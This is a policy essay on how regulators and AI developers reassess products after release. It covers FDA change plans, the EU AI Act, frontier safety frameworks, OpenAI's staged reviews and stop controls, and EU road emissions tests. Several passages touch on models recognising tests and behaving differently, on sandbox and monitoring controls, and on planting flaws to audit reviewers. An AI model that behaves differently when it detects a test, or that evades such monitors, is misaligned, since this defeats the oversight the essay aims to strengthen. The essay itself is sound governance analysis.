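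- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It specifies whether software or a person will install the change, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often to expect updates.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

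Suppose a company plans to retrain a sepsis tool every year on records from more hospitals. Its protocol might allow a release only if the new version detects at least 80% of cases in data not used for training. If a version falls short and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it has to record the failure and keep the old version in use.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as with the last one. If they compared it only with the last one, and each update were allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy, ten updates could all pass and leave the device ten points less accurate than the original.

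*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the current guidance, from August 2025, also covers when a change still needs a new application. A manufacturer generally needs one for a significant change outside its plan or for a listed change made without following the protocol, and usually for a change to the plan itself. A plan cannot alter what the device is for. A company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

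If a manufacturer has a plan for changing its device, the FDA expects it to monitor safety and performance as it makes those changes, although the guidance is not binding. For some devices, monitoring is a condition of sale. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) gives the example of Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose type of device requires a plan for managing performance after release. All manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. But a 510(k) clearance does not expire, so a locked device that nobody changes or complains about may never be reviewed again.

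A change control plan limits the risk from updates, but it isn't designed to find a fault the model had from the start. If Epic had retrained its first sepsis model under such a plan, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis, each new version could have passed its tests and still had the main fault.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. For many regulated products and some biometric systems, an independent organisation called a notified body does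 it and issues a certificate.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's purpose. A system that keeps learning in use may change without a new assessment in ways that the provider specified in advance, much as under an FDA plan.

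Article 44 also limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. The provider can renew it only after a reassessment. A company that assesses its own hiring software has no such certificate, so no expiry date requires it to reassess the software.

Once a system is in use, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, they also may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, which is a good reason to preserve the model's exact checkpoint and settings.

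A newly discovered flaw in an unchanged system is not a substantial modification. The provider must still correct, disable or withdraw the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. National authorities can order a withdrawal, and a notified body can suspend the system's certificate.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The articles on monitoring and incident reports were not postponed, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applying to many regulated products since 2 August 2026. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how much an authority could enforce before 2028. The European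 Commission, the EU's executive, has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template.

The 2026 regulation also clarifies an exemption that favours freezing a system's design. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant starting date, it can keep selling that model without new certification "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". If the design changes significantly, the full requirements apply.

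### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's entire life cycle and recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work.

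A developer that follows the Code explains in a model report why it considers the risks acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet the Code, OpenAI will revise a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The framework's examples are further post-training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

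OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. But it will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- The company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first exception could apply to almost any frozen model, so the scheduled check might end without a new report even if the model has had a flaw since its release. An incident or a new test result could still lead to an update, but only if someone noticed the incident or ran the test.

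The exception also fits poorly with OpenAI's position, elsewhere in its framework, that a single round of capability tests gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more. If so, unchanged weights are a weak reason to skip a new test.

A more promising provision requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might no longer hold. For example, a company might justify releasing a model by arguing that the model cannot recognise a certain kind of test. Evidence that it can would then reopen the decision, whenever that evidence arrived. This works only if somebody keeps checking the conditions, and outsiders could check them too if developers published them.

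The Commission can now act on its own initiative. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could therefore run a new test on a model that has not changed since release. A recall would not remove copies of open weights that had already been downloaded.

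The 2026 regulation also made the AI Office responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one authority can examine both the model and the product.

### What developers have promised

Developers' own policies have usually tied reassessment to growth in a model's abilities. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. These triggers suit a company about to train a stronger model, but a frozen model would not set off the compute trigger, however long people used it.

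Both companies have since revised their policies. In February 2026 Anthropic added reports, every three to six months, on the risks from its models. These reports can reflect new evidence about an old checkpoint, which a trigger based on compute cannot.

Under its framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, but it is not required to. OpenAI also promises to review the framework itself at least every 12 months, but it could do this without testing any model again.

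Outside reviewers have found such policies generally poorly specified. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks, which is the gap that matters most for finding a flaw that certification missed. The scores measure what the policies contain, so a company with a vague policy could still do careful work.

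METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft policy for an imaginary developer and can be used as a standard for comparison. It is based mainly on the EU Code and has separate parts on monitoring methods, independent external assessors and updates to model reports.

### Reviews in stages and a quick way to stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them. At public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

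*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of announcements, had presented Control Room as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

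Stages have already helped once, when OpenAI paused access to its long-running model during limited internal use, before any customer had it.

The 35-second limit applies to research jobs and counts from the order to stop. For an ordinary fault, most of the delay comes before that order. The assistant that fails 100 times a day would fail 200 times before the monitor found the fault, and another 35 seconds would add about 0.04 failures. But 35 seconds may be too long for an agent that can delete a database with one command.

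OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would move part of the review even earlier. It argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is difficult to make such a case as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

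### Road tests for cars already in use

European car regulation addresses products that behave differently in tests than in normal use. Regulators were already preparing road tests when the Volkswagen scandal broke, and they introduced them in stages afterwards. To get a new model approved, a manufacturer now has to measure its emissions on public roads with portable equipment. The test drive takes about an hour and a half to two hours and covers town, country and motorway driving. At first, a car on the road could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators have since reduced this to 1.1 times.

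Testing continues after the cars are sold. Manufacturers must check samples of three to ten cars that are up to five years old or have covered up to 100,000 kilometres. Approval authorities run their own checks, and accredited independent laboratories can test cars too. Since September 2020, each EU country has also had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered there in the previous year, though not every test concerns emissions. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

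The rules make cheating harder because road conditions vary more than laboratory conditions, and because the manufacturer doesn't control every test. An AI regulator could copy both features by buying access to a model through ordinary customer accounts and taking test tasks from recent real work. It could then compare the results with those in the developer's report. This would also test the servers and filters that customers use.

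The comparison has limits. A road test must meet set conditions for temperature, speed and the like, so a manufacturer could still design a car to behave well under those conditions. A language model can check every sentence an assessor writes for signs of a test.

The table compares the arrangements described so far.

| Rules or policy | What leads to a new look | Who looks | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
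| FDA, medical devices | Significant change outside a plan, reports of harm | Manufacturer, FDA | Manufacturer, FDA |
| EU, high-risk AI (mostly not yet in force) | Substantial modification, expiry of a certificate, serious incident | Provider, sometimes a notified body, national authorities | Provider, national authorities |
| EU, general-purpose models | Weakened case for safety, serious incident, six-monthly decision | Developer, AI Office | Developer, Commission |
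| OpenAI's stages | Move to the next stage, incident | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| EU, cars in use | Routine sampling, suspicion of a fault | Manufacturer, authorities, independent laboratories | National authorities, Commission |

### Objections and replies

Companies object to the cost of repeated reviews. The European Union accepted a version of this argument when it postponed the high-risk rules, citing late technical standards and a heavier burden than it had expected. Cost is a good reason not to repeat a whole evaluation on unchanged weights, which would find very little, but a much weaker reason to skip a review limited to new evidence. If researchers have developed five useful new tests since the original evaluation, an assessor could run those five and read the incident reports instead of repeating all 50 parts of the evaluation.

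A fault also continues to do harm while its fix awaits approval. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, and users would have been worse off if the company had first had to wait for a month-long review. Regulators could avoid this delay by authorising in advance a return to an earlier certified checkpoint. A newly trained repair is harder to approve without review, because nobody has tested it in use and, like Volkswagen's 2014 update, it could make the fault worse.

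Reviews may also discourage repairs, and the EU's exemption for unchanged designs could have this effect. Suppose a company has sold a hiring system since before December 2027 and later finds that it undervalues applicants with career breaks. The company can keep selling the system without a conformity assessment if it leaves the design alone, but must meet the full requirements if the repair counts as a significant change. The AI Act would then make the repair more expensive than doing nothing, though discrimination law may still give the company a reason to fix the fault.

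The usual answer is to approve changes in advance, which works for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on newer records. It works less well for missed flaws, because the FDA wants planned changes to be specific and nobody can describe the repair for a flaw they have not found. A regulator could instead offer a fast review for urgent repairs, with a limited release and a deadline for fuller testing. Repairing a product would still be more burdensome than leaving it alone, but the difference would be smaller.

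The objection about company data is the most serious for finding missed flaws, because under each set of rules the company that would have to pay for a repair also collects most of the evidence that one is needed. Under a change control plan, the manufacturer tests its own updates, and the FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made according to the plan are adequate. Providers of high-risk AI in Europe will run their own monitoring. A developer that follows the Code decides whether it has grounds to update its report.

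Companies know their products best and face heavy penalties for misleading a regulator, but penalties do little about faults that a company has overlooked in good faith. Outside tests would help, and so would letting a regulator choose a random sample of real sessions for independent reviewers to read under privacy protections. The Commission's access to models makes the outside tests possible, but it would have to request records of how people use the models separately.

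### Duties on paper and faults found

The rules would be easier to judge if there were public counts of the faults found under them. For medical AI, the closest thing is the FDA's recall database, but the number of recalls doesn't show how many faults were found through required monitoring and how many through complaints. Europe's rules for high-risk AI are too new to have a record. For general-purpose models, a decision not to update a report may leave no public trace, so outsiders can't tell whether the review was careful or brief.

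There is better evidence from cars, where roadside measurements have found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel models approved under the road-test rules than from the generation before. This suggests that manufacturers built cleaner cars once they expected tests on the road, although other changes in engine design may have contributed. The measurements do not show how often checks on cars in use catch a fault that approval missed.

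AI regulators could directly measure how often reviewers catch problems by borrowing a method from auditing games. They could insert records of known misbehaviour into the sessions that a company's reviewers check, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the reviewers report. They could also include a model with a planted flaw among those sent for re-approval. If reviewers missed eight of ten planted flaws, a clean review of a real model would deserve little confidence, even if the company had followed every procedure.
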